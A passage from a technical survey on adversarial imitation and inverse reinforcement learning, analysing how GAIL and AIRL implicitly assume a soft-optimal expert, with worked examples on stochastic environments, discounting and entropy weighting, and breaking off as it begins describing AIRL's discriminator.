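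Recent work on energy-based models still addresses the same gap. Dai and Du write maximum likelihood as the game with K equal to minus the entropy, and observe that for any fixed generator the objective is only a lower bound on the loss to be minimised. When the generator falls behind the energy, further training improves the bound but may not improve the likelihood. *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (2025) adds an upper bound to the lower one, and criticises an earlier method for offering no guarantee on its entropy estimate. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) replaces the generator with a short chain of noisy steps towards lower energy. Any difference between the chain's samples and the model's biases the gradient, and the bias is worst when the chain fails to reach the regions of lowest energy. To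 counter this, the paper adds a loss that pushes the sampler towards low energy and diverse outputs while the energy function stays fixed. Guided cost learning set the same two aims for its policy in 2016.

Other designs do not need the energy to be meaningful after training. *Latent Diffusion-GAN* (2026) extends the autoencoder scheme to a compressed representation of images, where the energy is used to guide the generator. Imitation is easier in one respect, because a policy's action probabilities are available at every step and the entropy needs no separate estimator. But treating the trajectory as a single object is a problem, since log q(τ) adds up a hundred or more random terms and the discriminator makes only one classification for all of them. AIRL applies the same construction to individual steps.

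## Does the derivation still hold when the environment is random?

The adversarial derivation starts from a Boltzmann distribution over trajectories, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(reward). That distribution describes a soft-optimal expert only if every action has exactly one possible result. In a random environment, it describes an agent that overestimates its chance of good outcomes. The policy trained by adversarial imitation learning is mostly unaffected, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel out of the policy's objective.

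### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an expert at temperature 1 makes a single decision. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2 or −2 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0. A soft-optimal expert compares these expected rewards and chooses the risky action with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

To apply the Boltzmann formula to a random environment, the usual move is to multiply in the transition probabilities:

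p_θ(τ) ∝ p(s_0) Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · exp( Σ_t r_θ(s_t,a_t) )

The example has three trajectories. The safe one has weight e = 2.72, the winning gamble ½e² = 3.69, and the losing gamble ½e^−2 = 0.07. The gamble's share of the total is 3.76/6.48, or about 58%, so the model expert is now more likely to choose the gamble, even though it is worse on average.

Under the maximum-entropy distribution over paths, 98% of gambles also win, which no policy can achieve with a fair coin. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) makes the general point that, in a random environment, this distribution may not factor into a policy and the environment's dynamics.

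The two models' predictions differ more as the temperature falls and the expert becomes more rational. At temperature 0.1, the causal model predicts that the expert gambles about once in 22,000 decisions, while the trajectory model predicts that it gambles almost every time. At temperature 10, both predict that it gambles close to half the time.

We can locate the error by writing out how likely a soft-optimal expert's actions are. With α = 1 and no discounting, each action has log-probability Q_soft − V_soft, which is r + E[V_soft(s′)] − V_soft(s). Adding these up along a trajectory gives

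Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t) = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) − V_soft(s_0) − Σ_t ( V_soft(s_{t+1}) − E[V_soft(s_{t+1})] )

The last sum measures luck, which is how much better each next state turned out than the expert expected. In a deterministic environment this sum is zero and the Boltzmann form follows, as Gleave and Toyer prove for a fixed starting state. In the gamble, winning brings a return of 2 and luck of 2, while losing brings −2 of each. The two outcomes are equally likely because return minus luck is zero in both cases, but the Boltzmann formula uses the return without subtracting luck.

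### Which entropy to maximise

Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories is also a mistake in a random environment. Gleave and Toyer split that entropy into two parts:

H(trajectory) = H(π) + Σ_t γ^t H(S_t | S_{t−1}, A_{t−1})

The first part is the causal entropy, the randomness of the expert's choices. The second is the randomness of the transitions, which the expert affects only by choosing actions whose results are more or less uncertain. An agent that earns a bonus for transition randomness will therefore seek out uncertain results for their own sake. In the example, the coin toss adds log 2 = 0.69 to the value of gambling, and an agent that maximised expected reward plus trajectory entropy would gamble 42% of the time.

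*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second part "bonus entropy" and warns that it can draw a policy towards the most random regions of the environment. The survey also distinguishes causal entropy from the ordinary conditional entropy of actions given states, which conditions each action on later states too. In the example, the outcome reveals the action, so the conditional entropy is zero for every policy. The causal entropy of the soft-optimal expert is 0.58, because the expert has to choose before the coin lands.

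The entropy bonus accounts for 42%, not 58%, so the transition-weighted formula must contain another error. The table compares the values that four models assign to the gamble, when the safe action has a value of 1.

| Model of the expert | Value of gambling | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward plus causal entropy | 0 | 27% |
| Expected reward plus trajectory entropy | 0.69 | 42% |
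| Trajectories weighted by transition probability times exp(r) | 1.33 | 58% |
| Possible trajectories weighted by exp(r) alone | 2.02 | 73% |

Weighting by the transition probabilities removes the bonus for the coin's randomness, so the last two values differ by 0.69. The remaining 1.33 comes from treating the coin as partly under the expert's control.

### Luck as something the agent controls

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the clearest account of this error. This tutorial derives the maximum-entropy model from a different starting point. It adds a binary variable to each time step that records whether the step was "optimal", which has probability exp(r). (Subtracting a constant from every reward keeps this probability below 1.) Conditioning on every step being optimal gives exactly the transition-weighted distribution above.

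But learning that everything went well is evidence about the environment as well as about the actions. Someone who hears that a gambler came out ahead will infer that the coin landed well. When Levine works backwards through the time steps, the value of an action comes out as

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

where the soft Bellman equation has E[V(s′)]. One excellent outcome can dominate the average of the exponentials even if it is unlikely and the alternatives are terrible. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.001 and −5 otherwise is worth about −5 on average, but this formula values it at 3.09.

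Levine interprets the formula as describing an agent that can alter the dynamics but incurs a penalty that depends on how far they depart from the true ones. The figures for the gamble fit this interpretation. The imagined agent biases the coin to win 98% of the time, which gives an average payoff of 1.93. Subtracting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the biased coin and a fair one, which is 0.60, leaves 1.33.

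In inverse reinforcement learning, the error appears in the inferred reward. Suppose the real expert is soft-optimal and gambles 27% of the time, and we fit the transition-weighted model with a separate reward for each outcome. The best fit gives winning and losing the same reward, 1 below the safe payoff. This is because the model assumes the expert can influence the coin, so an even split of wins and losses implies that the expert is indifferent between them. Under the causal model, the data determine only the average of the two rewards, so the true values of 2 and −2 remain possible.

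If we instead assume that the reward is some multiple θ of the payoff, fitting the causal model recovers the true θ = 1. Fitting the transition-weighted model gives θ = 0.11, which implies that the expert hardly cares about the payoff. With that value, the model predicts that the expert gambles 48% of the time. The estimate is low because a larger θ would make the model predict more lucky outcomes than the expert actually gets.

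### How the adversarial papers handle it

In a footnote, Finn and colleagues restrict their formula to deterministic environments. They add that a more general form exists for random ones and that the analysis stays largely the same, because the transition probabilities do not depend on the reward parameters and so cancel in every likelihood ratio.

A discriminator that compares the expert's trajectories with the policy's doesn't need the transition probabilities, because they appear in both trajectory distributions and cancel. But for a soft-optimal expert, this leaves the product of the action probabilities, whose logarithm is the return corrected for luck in the transitions. Replacing that product with exp(−c_θ)/Z, where c_θ is the negative of the expert's reward, models the expert as the optimistic agent again. The footnote therefore justifies using the discriminator as a classifier,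 but not interpreting its cost as the negative of the expert's reward.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces AIRL and places it in the maximum causal entropy framework. It defines the expert as the policy that maximises discounted reward plus causal entropy. It gives the likelihood of a demonstration as the transition-weighted Boltzmann formula, and notes that this simplifies to an energy-based model under deterministic dynamics. In a random environment, the definition and the formula describe different experts. In the example, one gambles 27% of the time and the other 58%.

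*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) repeats the mix-up. It assumes that demonstrations come from a soft-optimal policy, then gives the transition-weighted formula as that policy's trajectory likelihood.

What saves the trained policy is the way it approximates p_θ. In the appendix of the AIRL paper, as in guided cost learning, the policy minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own trajectory distribution to the model's. The policy can change only its action probabilities, so its trajectories have density π(τ) = p(s_0) Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t). The starting and transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel:

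KL( π(τ) ‖ p_θ(τ) ) = log Z − E_π[ Σ_t ( r_θ(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) ]

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising expected reward plus causal entropy. The solution is the soft-optimal policy, which chooses the gamble with probability 27%, even though the gamble has probability 58% under the target distribution.

Levine presents the same step as a deliberate fix, in which preventing the approximating distribution from changing the dynamics recovers the ordinary soft Bellman equations. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) likewise calls the target distribution "possibly unrealizable", because a policy sets the controls but not the dynamics.

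The policy never matches the target p_θ. In the example, the smallest possible divergence is log 6.48 − log(1 + e) = 0.56, whereas a policy that matched p_θ would have a divergence of zero. The direction of the divergence also matters, because a policy that minimised KL(p_θ ‖ π) instead would copy the target's action frequencies and gamble 58% of the time.

The gap affects the reward update. Fu and colleagues derive the gradient of the likelihood as the expert's average reward gradient minus its average under p_θ. Their proof requires a fully trained policy to reproduce the state and action frequencies of p_θ, but a policy generally cannot do this in a random environment.

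Taken literally, this gradient would move the reward away from the true one. At the correct value, θ = 1, the expert's average payoff is 0.73 but the average under p_θ is 1.54, so the update lowers θ. If the second average comes from the soft-optimal policy's samples instead, it is also 0.73, and θ stays at 1. The difference between the two averages is then exactly the gradient of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. So an algorithm can start from the wrong likelihood and still learn the right reward, as long as it does not correct its samples to match that likelihood.

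Guided cost learning does make the correction through its importance weights. With samples from the soft-optimal policy, the exact weights would be 4.2 for each win and 0.08 for each loss. More accurate importance sampling would therefore bring the fitted reward closer to the optimistic agent's.

### Discounting

A discount factor causes another mismatch, even in a deterministic environment. In the AIRL paper's objective, γ^t multiplies both the reward and the entropy at step t. In its likelihood, γ^t multiplies only the reward, as exp(γ^t r). Later rewards therefore carry less weight relative to entropy, as if the expert's temperature rose to α/γ^t at step t.

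The 90/10 expert from earlier repeats the same choice forever, with γ = 0.9. A soft-optimal expert picks the first action 90% of the time at every step. Under the discounted likelihood, the odds of that action at step t are 9 to the power γ^t, so its probability falls toward 50%, reaching 68% at step 10 and 57% at step 20. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not fix this, because the resulting objective discounts the reward but not the entropy. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by working in the undiscounted case throughout their proof.

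Gleave and Toyer's remedy weights each action's log-probability by γ^t. This keeps the Boltzmann form, but the resulting values are no longer a probability distribution. At step 10, for example, the values for the 90/10 expert's two actions are 0.96 and 0.45, which add up to 1.41 instead of 1.

Levine describes another way to include the discount: at every step the process ends with probability 1 − γ, and there is no reward afterwards. This makes every discounted problem random, so the transition-weighted model's optimistic bias also applies to termination. With γ = 0.9, a future worth 5 should count for 4.5, but the optimistic formula gives 4.9, as if the agent could make survival more likely. For a future worth −5, the formula gives −2.2 instead of −4.5, as if the agent could make termination more likely. The causal version gives the ordinary discounted values in both cases.

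### A test that separates the two models

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) introduces a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people. One of them, RiskyPath, tests for this error with a simplified version of an example from Ziebart's thesis. From the start, the agent can reach the goal safely in two steps, or try a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a trap. The reward per time step is 1 at the goal and −100 in the trap. The agent cannot leave either one, and an episode lasts five steps. The shortcut's only advantage is that it sometimes reaches the goal one step sooner.

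With these rewards and a temperature of 1, the transition-weighted model takes the shortcut about 69% of the time, while the causal model almost never does.

Freire and colleagues gave the imitation and inverse reinforcement learning algorithms demonstrations from an optimal expert, and trained each for 500,000 time steps with each of 15 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. On RiskyPath, the 2008 maximum-entropy algorithm scored poorly and the maximum causal entropy algorithm scored well, as the theory predicts. GAIL and AIRL also avoided the 2008 algorithm's error. Freire and colleagues attribute this to both algorithms evaluating state-action pairs individually, whereas the 2008 model evaluates whole trajectories.

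The task has only four states, and its designers built it to expose this one fault, so the result does not show how serious the fault is in practice. Robotics benchmarks may rarely reveal it. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) observes that imitation methods which learn a model of the environment mostly address deterministic settings and have difficulty in random ones. RiskyPath also provides little evidence about the entropy assumption itself, because its expert was optimal and never took the shortcut.

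## Where does GAIL build in a soft-optimal expert?

GAIL derives its classifier without specifying a distribution over trajectories, so the optimistic agent never appears in the derivation. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) start from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and eliminate the reward, which leaves an objective with two terms. The first measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the expert's, and a classifier can estimate it without any assumption about why the expert acted as it did. The second is the learner's entropy. The soft-optimal model of the expert remains only in this entropy term, which has zero weight in most of the paper's experiments.

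### A penalty on costs

Ho and Ermon work with costs, so c = −r again. They let the cost be any function of state and action. With a finite set of recordings, so large a family would overfit, so they subtract a convex penalty ψ(c), called the regulariser. Inverse reinforcement learning then means finding the cost c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min_π ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_{π_E}[c]

where E_π[c] is the expected discounted total cost of the policy π. The minimisation in the middle is the soft-optimal agent at temperature 1. It predicts how somebody with cost c would behave, and it also appears on its own as

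RL(c) = the policy that minimises E_π[c] − H(π)

The traditional procedure first finds c and then computes the imitator, RL(c). Ho and Ermon's main theorem characterizes the resulting policy, so an algorithm can search for it directly.

### From policies to occupancy measures

The proof needs a convex problem. Expected cost is a complicated function of the action probabilities, because a change in an early state alters how often the policy reaches later ones. In terms of the occupancy measure, however, it is just the linear sum Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a). A non-negative function ρ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

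Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p_0(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)

The left side counts visits to s. The right side counts episodes that start in s plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. These equations are linear, so any mixture of two valid occupancy measures is valid too. The causal entropy becomes

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) log( ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s,a′) )

since the fraction is π(a|s). Ho and Ermon prove that this function is strictly concave: a mixture of two different occupancy measures has more entropy than the average of their two entropies.

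GAIL's derivation also uses a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) points out that policies with equal occupancy measures are guaranteed to agree only in the states they visit. This doesn't affect a lone imitator, which never reaches the other states. But in a game with several players, an opponent can steer the imitator into an unvisited state, and the paper shows that even a perfect match to the experts' occupancy measure can then leave it badly exploitable.

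### Eliminating the cost

Put everything into one function:

L(ρ,c) = Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c − H(ρ) − ψ(c)

Inverse reinforcement learning minimises L over ρ, then maximises the result over c. Because L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the set of valid ρ is closed and bounded, a minimax theorem lets us swap the two operations without changing the value. If a best cost c* exists, it is therefore part of a saddle point (ρ*, c*), where changing ρ alone cannot lower L and changing c alone cannot raise it.

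Now run reinforcement learning on c*. This minimises L(ρ,c*) over ρ, since the terms −Σ ρ_E c* and −ψ(c*) are fixed. The saddle point's ρ* minimises the same function. A strictly convex function has only one minimiser, so reinforcement learning must return ρ*. But ρ* also solves the swapped problem, in which c is chosen last:

min over ρ of [ max over c of ( Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) ) − H(ρ) ]

The inner maximum is by definition the convex conjugate of ψ, written ψ*, evaluated at ρ − ρ_E. So the policy that comes out of inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is the one that minimises

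ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

The cost has gone. What remains is a measure of mismatch, whose form depends on ψ, and the entropy.

GAIL's model of the expert enters at the uniqueness step, where the entropy term H makes each cost produce exactly one behaviour. A cost gap of ln 9 between the two actions, for example, produces the 90/10 split. Without H, the agent in the middle would be an ordinary optimiser. The 90/10 expert would again get equal costs for both actions, and reinforcement learning on those costs could return any mixture of the two. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that entropy regularisation alone still does not make the reward unique, because adding constants or potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged.

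### No penalty at all

If ψ is constant, the maximum over c is infinite whenever ρ differs from ρ_E, because the cost can grow without limit at a state-action pair where they differ. The learner must therefore match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Only one policy does this, so the entropy term doesn't affect which policy is chosen.

The entropy term still determines the cost. The costs are Lagrange multipliers, one for each state-action pair, just as the components of θ were the multipliers for the features in the older algorithm. As before, doubling the weight on the entropy doubles the gap between the 90/10 expert's two costs and leaves the policy unchanged. If an expert never takes some available action, that action would need an infinite cost, so no optimal cost exists, although exact matching is still well defined.

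Ho and Ermon reject exact matching as impractical. Most state-action pairs never appear in a finite set of recordings of the expert, so an exact match would require the learner never to visit them. It would also impose one constraint per pair. They therefore look for a ψ that tolerates small mismatches.

### The penalty that produces a classifier

Their choice is

ψ_GA(c) = E_{π_E}[ −c − log(1 − e^c) ]

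if c is negative everywhere, and infinity otherwise. For each pair that the expert visits, the penalty is smallest at c = −log 2. It rises without limit as c approaches zero, and roughly in proportion as c becomes very negative.

The formula looks arbitrary until we compute its conjugate. For a single state-action pair, the quantity to maximise is

(ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ρ_E ( −c − log(1 − e^c) ) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c)

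Since c is negative, e^c lies between 0 and 1, and we can write c = log(1 − D) for some number D in the same range. Summing over pairs gives

ψ_GA*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of ( E_π[log(1 − D)] + E_{π_E}[log D] )

This is the discriminator's usual classification loss with its sign reversed, applied to single state-action pairs. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their D is 1 − D here.) The best classifier is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Up to a constant, the value it reaches is

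D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ M) + KL(ρ_E ‖ M), with M = ½ρ_π + ½ρ_E

which is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence as defined earlier. GAIL minimises

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λ H(π)

The derivation itself produces λ = 1. Ho and Ermon then treat λ as an adjustable weight that may be zero.

The classifier compares how often two agents do something, without referring to reward, preference or skill. It could compare two weather records in the same way. The paper's appendix derives other divergences similarly from other classification losses, and those don't model why the expert acts either.

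In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first runs the current policy and updates a discriminator network to distinguish the new samples from the recordings. It then improves the policy under the cost log(1 − D) using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one step.

### The entropy weight is a temperature

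For λ above zero, dividing the whole objective by λ gives ψ*/λ − H without changing the best policy. The function ψ*/λ is itself a conjugate. If we penalise costs by ψ(λc)/λ, then substituting c′ = λc gives

max over c of ( x·c − ψ(λc)/λ ) = (1/λ) max over c′ of ( x·c′ − ψ(c′) ) = ψ*(x)/λ

where x stands for ρ − ρ_E. So GAIL with weight λ is still inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, with a temperature-1 agent and a rescaled penalty. We can equally keep the original penalty and let the agent minimise E_π[c] − λH(π). In that form λ is the temperature α of the agent that the derivation assumes.

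GAIL can copy an expert exactly only if the expert is soft-optimal, at temperature λ, for a cost that minimises ψ. At the saddle point, when ρ equals ρ_E, the term Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c is zero for every cost, so the best cost is one that minimises ψ. The learner is soft-optimal for that cost, so an expert it matches exactly must be too.

If ψ is constant, every cost minimises it, so any expert who gives each action some probability satisfies the condition. Older methods, known as apprenticeship learning, restrict the cost to a fixed set, which is equivalent to setting ψ to zero inside the set and infinity outside. They copy an expert exactly if some cost in the set explains the behaviour. Suppose each of our two actions has its own cost and the vector of the two costs has length at most 1. The largest possible gap between them is then √2 ≈ 1.41. At λ = 1, matching the 90/10 expert requires a gap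 of 2.20, so the learner chooses the expert's preferred action only 80% of the time. At any λ below 0.64, the required gap fits inside the set and the learner matches the expert exactly.

ψ_GA is much stricter. Its only minimiser is the flat cost −log 2, and the soft-optimal response to a flat cost is to maximise entropy. With any λ above zero, GAIL exactly copies only an expert who was already as random as possible. For the 90/10 expert, setting the derivative of the objective to zero requires log(1 − D) + λ log π to be the same for both actions. Solving this numerically gives:

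| λ | Learner's probability of the first action | D, first action | D, second action | Gap in −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 89.96% | 0.5001 | 0.4990 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1 | 85.9% | 0.512 | 0.415 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 0.581 | 0.222 | 0.62 |

The learner prefers the first action only if the classifier rewards it more than the alternative, and the classifier does so only while the learner and expert differ. Training therefore settles on a weaker preference than the expert's. At λ = 1, the value the derivation produces, the learner has lost most of the expert's preference.

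At λ = 0, every expert meets the condition, because the learner is an ordinary optimiser and every policy is optimal for a flat cost. The theorem about inverse reinforcement learning doesn't cover this case, since it requires dividing by λ, but the objective still has a unique best occupancy measure because D_JS is zero only at a match. Someone who intends to watch one episode every evening and watches three, or who reliably takes the worse of two actions, is as easy to match as a perfect maximiser.

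GAIL matches how often the expert takes each action in each state, so it does assume that the state contains whatever the expert's choices depend on. If the expert strictly alternates between two actions in the same state, the learner will choose between them almost at random, taking each about half the time. Adding the previous action to the state would remove this limitation, which is unrelated to rationality.

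### What the experiments used

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a running humanoid with 17 action dimensions. They used TRPO to train experts on each task's known cost function and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. They then trained GAIL, behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship learning methods on these recordings.

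GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated bodies, and usually did better than the other methods. On the humanoid with 80 recorded trajectories, its average return was 10,201, compared with 9,575 for the expert and 1,397 for behavioral cloning. With 240 trajectories, behavioral cloning reached 5,661.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" used λ = 0 on every task except Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. On Reacher, the expert scored −4.09 and a random policy scored −43.21. The imitating policies had these average returns:

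| Recorded trajectories | Cloning | GAIL, λ = 0 | GAIL, λ = 0.001 | GAIL, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −10.97 | −67.23 | −32.37 | −46.72 |
| 11 | −6.23 | −6.06 | −6.61 | −9.26 |
| 18 | −4.76 | −8.25 | −5.66 | −5.04 |

With four trajectories, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 produced a statistically significant improvement over seven training runs, by a one-sided test at the 5% level. This is the paper's only evidence in favour of the entropy term, and it is weak. With the same four trajectories, GAIL without entropy did worse than random actions, and cloning beat GAIL at all three settings of λ. With 11 trajectories, λ = 0 did best of the three, and with 18 it did worst.

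So on eight of nine tasks, GAIL worked without the soft-optimal agent in its objective. A weight of 0.001 is also too small to be much of an assumption about how random the expert is, since it would move the 90/10 learner by 0.04 of a percentage point. The benefit on Reacher more plausibly came from keeping the policy varied during training, when four short recordings gave the discriminator little data.

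GAIL's experiments do not test whether experts are soft-optimal. The experts were trained with TRPO, which maximises expected return without an entropy bonus, and the noise left in their policies depends largely on how long they trained. The learner is scored on its return under the true cost, and it can match the expert's return while being more or less random than the expert.

### A flat discriminator is not a reward

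When GAIL with λ = 0 succeeds completely, ρ_π equals ρ_E and the best discriminator is 1/2 everywhere. The reward −log(1 − D) is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every action in every state the expert visits. A new agent trained on that reward would learn nothing about the task. It would still learn to stay upright if the program ended an episode when the robot fell and gave no reward afterwards, because a constant positive reward favours long episodes. This would happen with any expert, so it isn't evidence that the reward has recovered the expert's preferences.

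Earlier in training, the discriminator's output varies across states and actions, and this variation guides the policy's updates. Ho and Ermon therefore call the discriminator a local cost function. It reflects the difference between the expert and the current learner, so if the learner takes a good action more often than the expert does, the discriminator will give that action a low reward even though the expert prefers it.

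Finn and colleagues hold that GAIL still contains a cost implicitly, and the algebra supports them up to a point. The log-odds of the best discriminator are log ρ_E − log ρ_π. Adding the policy's own log-probability gives

log( D/(1 − D) ) + log π(a|s) = log π_E(a|s) + log( ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s) )

where ρ(s) is the total over actions. Once the learner visits states as often as the expert, the last term is zero and the sum is log π_E(a|s). For a soft-optimal expert this is the soft advantage divided by α. The density-aware discriminator builds a similar correction into the network.

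But at convergence the discriminator's log-odds are zero, so the sum reduces to log π. We can therefore get the implicit cost without the discriminator, by taking the logarithm of the learned policy. We can do this calculation for any expert, but to call the result a reward, or even an advantage, we have to assume that the expert was soft-optimal. The matching at λ = 0 did not need that assumption.

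With a small positive λ, the discriminator retains a weak trace of the same information. In the last column of the first table, the gap divided by λ is the learner's log-odds between the two actions. This is 0.62 at λ = 1, 1.8 at λ = 0.1 and 2.19 at λ = 0.001, close to the expert's 2.20. But as λ falls and the log-odds approach the expert's, the gap itself shrinks. At λ = 0.001 the two values of D differ by about 0.001, and the ordinary error of a trained network would swamp that.

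### Does the entropy term stop GAIL from converging?

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models the training of the policy and discriminator as a system of differential equations. It finds that the desired outcome, π = π_E and D = 1/2, is not an equilibrium (a point where both would stop changing). The paper attributes this to the entropy term and shows that setting the term's weight λ to 0 restores the equilibrium.

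The conclusion is correct except when the expert already maximises causal entropy. It also follows from GAIL's objective, which for positive λ is not minimised at the expert's policy. However, the proof's formula for the drift mistakenly omits the log-probability of the first action itself. By that formula, the 90/10 learner would stay at 90%. With the missing term restored, the entropy pushes the learner towards the rarer action, as the first table shows.

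Luo and colleagues connect this result to GAIL's well-known oscillating training curves. The entropy term cannot be the whole explanation, because setting λ = 0 removes it and the policy and discriminator still adapt to each other. Their full remedy would also correct the policy's updates, but that requires the expert's action probabilities, which are unavailable. The practical version adds a penalty (k/2)(D − 1/2)² to the discriminator's objective and leaves the policy's objective unchanged.

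The penalty works well on standard benchmarks. On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, it raised the average return from 2,087 to 2,411, close to the expert's 2,408, and on Hopper one variant converged five times faster. The learners' state distributions also ended up less than half as far from the expert's. But the penalty doesn't remove the entropy bias, because pulling D towards 1/2 weakens the reward and so gives the entropy more weight. In the single-decision example with λ = 0.1, the learner's probability of the first action falls from 86% to 85% at k = 1 and to 78% at k = 10. Luo and colleagues tried both values of k. The gains therefore probably come from damping the oscillation.

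We can also defend the entropy term without making any claim about the expert. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that any policy that maximises a concave function of its occupancy measure is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for some worst-case reward. GAIL's objective with its sign reversed is such a function. For the 90/10 expert at λ = 1, the worst-case reward is −log(1 − D) − log π, which equals 1.30 for both actions. The same 65% learner is therefore soft-optimal for a reward with a gap of 0.62 between the actions, and optimal in the ordinary sense for a reward with no gap. Which description applies depends on whether we count the entropy as part of the reward, and we cannot determine that from the expert's behaviour.

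On this reading, λ protects the learner against errors in the reward it trains on. Husain and colleagues trained agents on deliberately altered rewards in two simulated tasks and scored them on the true rewards. A moderate entropy weight did better than none, and a large one did worse. These agents learned from a reward, without an expert, so the result supports using entropy in imitation only indirectly, though it fits the pattern on Reacher with four trajectories.

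Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, replace GAIL's entropy term with a Kullback–Leibler penalty that keeps the learner near a chosen reference policy. If the reference is uniform, this penalty is equivalent to the entropy term. They also penalise the squared reward, and prove that the numbers of recordings and practice episodes needed for an error ε grow only as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, even when the expert's policy is stochastic. In comparable guarantees for ordinary imitation, these numbers usually grow as 1/ε².

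In this theorem, error means the distance from the best value of the regularised objective, with the penalty weights held fixed. A squared penalty is smallest when the reward is zero, and the learner responds to zero reward with the reference policy. By the same saddle-point argument, the regularised solution is the expert only if the expert already equals the reference. The learner can therefore converge quickly to that solution and still have a lasting bias.

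The size of the bias depends on the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a behavioural clone of the expert could serve as the reference. If a clone that picks the first action 88% of the time replaces the uniform policy in GAIL's objective at weight 1, the learner ends up picking that action 88.7% of the time, compared with 65% under the uniform reference.

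## Where does AIRL build in a soft-optimal expert?

Once GAIL's learner has matched the expert, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, which reveals nothing about what the expert preferred. AIRL retains that information by putting the policy's action probabilities inside the discriminator. We need to assume a soft-optimal expert only when we interpret the network inside the discriminator as the expert's advantage, a step the paper covers in half a line. Training the discriminator and the policy doesn't require this assumption.

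### From trajectories to single steps

Finn and colleagues described a discriminator for whole trajectories but did not test it. Fu and colleagues implemented it, to their knowledge for the first time, and called it GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning). It learned poorly, which they attribute to the high variance of estimates over whole trajectories and to a discriminator that easily overfits.

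Suppose the 90/10 expert makes 100 choices in a row, while the learner picks at random. Each choice of the first action adds log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the log-odds that the trajectory is the expert's, and each choice of the second subtracts 1.61. The log-odds average about 37 for expert trajectories and about −51 for learner trajectories, so the best discriminator is almost certain about nearly every trajectory. But a network can reach nearly the same loss with any function that separates the two groups widely, so training on this loss does little to move the network toward the right values.

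The policy also gets a noisy signal. Changing one choice shifts the log-odds of the trajectory by 2.20, but chance variation in the other 99 choices gives the log-odds a standard deviation of about 11. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) adds that a reward for complete trajectories rules out standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which need a reward at every step.

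AIRL classifies each state-action pair separately. Fifty demonstrations of 100 steps then supply 5,000 labelled examples instead of 50, and each action gets its own reward. Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations from an expert trained by TRPO. The average returns over five runs were:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
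| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

GAN-GCL did reasonably well only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer it was no better than a random policy, which scored −11.5. AIRL beat GAIL on two tasks and lost on the other two, and Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. Citing Ho and Ermon, they note that this result goes against a belief that inferring a reward first makes imitation less efficient.

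Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) report in *f-IRL* that AIRL performed poorly on similar tasks even after a great deal of tuning. However, their version used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a reward that depended only on the state. Fu and colleagues' own state-only version also did badly on Half-Cheetah, with a return of 891.9.

All these scores measure the policy's return under the true reward. They show that single-step classification works for imitation, but give no evidence about whether AIRL learns the reward the expert was pursuing.

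### The discriminator and the policy's reward

AIRL's discriminator is

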